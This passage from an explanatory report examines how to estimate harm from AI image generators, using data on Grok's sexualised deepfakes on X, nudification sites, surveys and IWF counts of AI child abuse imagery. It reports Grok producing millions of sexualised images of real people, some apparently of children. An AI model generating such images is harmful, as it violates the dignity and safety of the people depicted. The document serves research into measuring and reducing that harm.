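The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Using AI, the group classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaled up to all the pictures, that is about 3.0 million, or 65 per cent. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the posts, or 41 per cent, were sexualised pictures of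 women.

The two estimates are compatible. CCDH included men and children and covered 11 days, while the newspaper counted only women, over nine days. Sampling error would change CCDH's total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Sampling error matters more for CCDH's estimate of 23,338 pictures of children, which corresponds to only 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

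The definition of "sexualised" has a much larger effect. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Elon Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini, which would presumably have counted. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or establish who had consented. The number of pictures that harmed someone is therefore smaller than 3 million among these posts, but the count leaves out everything that users made privately.

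Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the pictures broke local laws, though opening an investigation does not establish that they did. A regulator with the power to demand X's records could examine material that CCDH could not, including the requests and the pictures that nobody posted.

### The system people use

X changed Grok during this period. It limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. But the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A tester who found Grok on X much improved on 15 January could have wrongly assumed the same of the app. A result from the first week of January would soon have been out of date even for X.

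For open models, the problem is that the same model can run in many products. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs that their creators had added a check on the finished output, and none checked what users submitted. Testing the bare model is therefore close to testing what users of these Spaces get, although the code review could have missed safeguards where a Space sends requests to an outside service that has its own checks. For ChatGPT, testing only the bare model would leave out most of the safeguards.

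### Easier tools

If a market stall on every corner sold pictures of purple umbrellas, closing a gap in one image product's safeguards would do little to reduce the number of such pictures in circulation, however high the product's attack success rate had been.

Sexual fakes come close to this situation, because someone determined to make one does not have to defeat ChatGPT's safeguards. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes commercial websites that undress people in photographs for as little as a few cents. Some claim to have done so since 2018, and their customers don't need technical skill or a way around safeguards. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, by Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, examines 20 such sites that were popular and easy to find. 404 Media reports that the researchers Chiara Puglielli and Anne Craanen found at least one route to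 such tools through each of three major search engines.

A failure in a popular product can add to the harm even when the same abuse is already possible elsewhere. Undressing sites had existed for years before Grok began producing these pictures, yet The New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites. Grok was probably more tempting because the photographs were already on X and the result appeared there in public. Developers therefore have to consider how easy their product makes the abuse, as well as whether it is possible elsewhere.

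Easier tools also matter less for harms that require a very capable model. In FVH-Bench, the test of pictures that serve a harmful purpose, GPT Image 2 produced far more usable results than the weakest models, so a forger might not find an equally good substitute.

### When a violation harms someone

A model can break a content rule without harming anyone. When Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models, the pictures showed a person who did not exist. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in their users' photographs were real. Their week of records shows what users tried to do, but the decoy Spaces gave those users no pictures they could use to hurt anyone.

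Surveys of possible victims measure harm more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one in which 2.2 per cent of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. People who never found out about such an image could not report it.

Surveying people about their own behaviour can reveal some of these hidden cases. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 3.2 per cent of adults admitted that they had made, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of another adult without permission. The rate was 6.1 per cent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the United States. The overall rate is lower than the average of these three, probably because the researchers weighted the countries by population. Some respondents may have concealed what they did, since this behaviour can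 be a crime.

Respondents most often targeted current or former sexual partners. Of those who had shared fakes, 56 per cent had shared images of men and 41 per cent images of women, although nearly all the undressing requests in the AI Forensics study concerned women. Both results may be right, because a man who shares a fake of a friend as a joke is doing something different from a man who digitally undresses a stranger in private. According to Infobae, much of this material circulates in direct messages or stays in private cloud storage, where journalists and researchers cannot count it.

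The survey also leaves out teenagers. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that nearly one in five of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had made sexual AI images or knew someone who had. The share who made such images themselves may be smaller, since a whole class may know one person who did.

### Counts of abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes the most detailed counts of AI-generated sexual images of children. Press reports of its figures appear to conflict, mostly because they use different units. The table compares 2024 and 2025, using IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) for the 2025 images and videos. The combined figure for 2024 follows from the 14 per cent increase reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The report counts come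 from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The image counts are the combined figures minus the videos.

| AI-generated material found | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

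A newspaper could report any of these rows as the change in AI abuse material. The apparent fall in images may not be real, because the IWF could have counted somewhat differently in the two years.

Watson reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and says this was about 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. This matches the 2025 count of 4,586 images, which 6,310 exceeds by 38 per cent, but not the combined total of 8,029 images and videos. The number of images found therefore rose sharply. Some reports give 3,440 videos for 2025 instead of 3,443, which is an earlier count.

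AI material is still a small part of the IWF's work. The foundation handled 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, and the 491 with AI material would be about 0.16 per cent of them.

The true share could be higher, because the IWF says its analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only when they already know the victim. The counts also depend on how many analysts the foundation has and where they look, so part of an increase can come from better searching. Most importantly for testers, the totals do not show which models made the pictures. Offenders who train open models on abuse images could have made most of them, and in that case perfect safeguards on every commercial product would hardly change the counts.

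According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children sent a British removal service 420 reports of faked or manipulated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports come from children who know they have been harmed. The count can include images made with ordinary editing software, and it leaves out every child who does not know about the image or is too ashamed to report it.

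### One per cent of an unknown number

None of these observations shows how many harmful pictures a particular product makes, and a published failure rate isn't enough to calculate the number. OpenAI's products make more than 3 billion images a week, and violating pictures got through on roughly 1 per cent of the adversarial prompts in its test. Multiplying the two gives 30 million a week, but that wrongly treats every user as an attacker.

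The correct calculation needs two more quantities:

violating pictures = N × (a × f + (1 − a) × g)

Here N is the number of requests, a is the share that are adversarial, f is the failure rate on adversarial requests and g is the failure rate on all others. The table uses N = 3 billion requests a week (with one picture each), f = 1 per cent and, for now, g = 0.

| Share of requests that are adversarial | Adversarial requests a week | Violating pictures a week |
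|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 million | 300,000 |
| 61 in 100, as in the AI Forensics study | 1.8 billion | 18 million |

The failure rate is the same in every row, yet the number of violating pictures ranges from 30 to 18 million. The last row is surely far too high for ChatGPT, but the failure rate does not help to choose between the others. A product that fails on 10 per cent of adversarial requests could produce fewer violating pictures than one that fails on 1 per cent, if it has fewer users or attackers.

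If only one in a million ordinary requests led to a violating picture, that would add about 3,000 such pictures a week, as many as all the adversarial requests in the second row produce. A test of adversarial prompts cannot measure this rate. The value of f is also uncertain, because real attackers may be more or less skilful than the people who wrote the test.

OpenAI could estimate the share of requests that are adversarial by having reviewers read a random sample. If they found 10 adversarial requests among 100,000, the share would be about 1 in 10,000. Sampling error would leave a range of about 5 to 18 per 100,000, or 1,400 to 5,500 violating pictures a week. Reviewers would have to read whole conversations, since an adversarial request, such as one to match an umbrella to a scarf, can look harmless by itself.

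Another method is to sample the pictures that users received, which avoids guessing at anyone's intentions. It requires a very large sample when violations are rare. If reviewers examined 3 million pictures and found no violation, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about one in a million. At 3 billion pictures a week, that would still allow up to about 3,000 violations a week.
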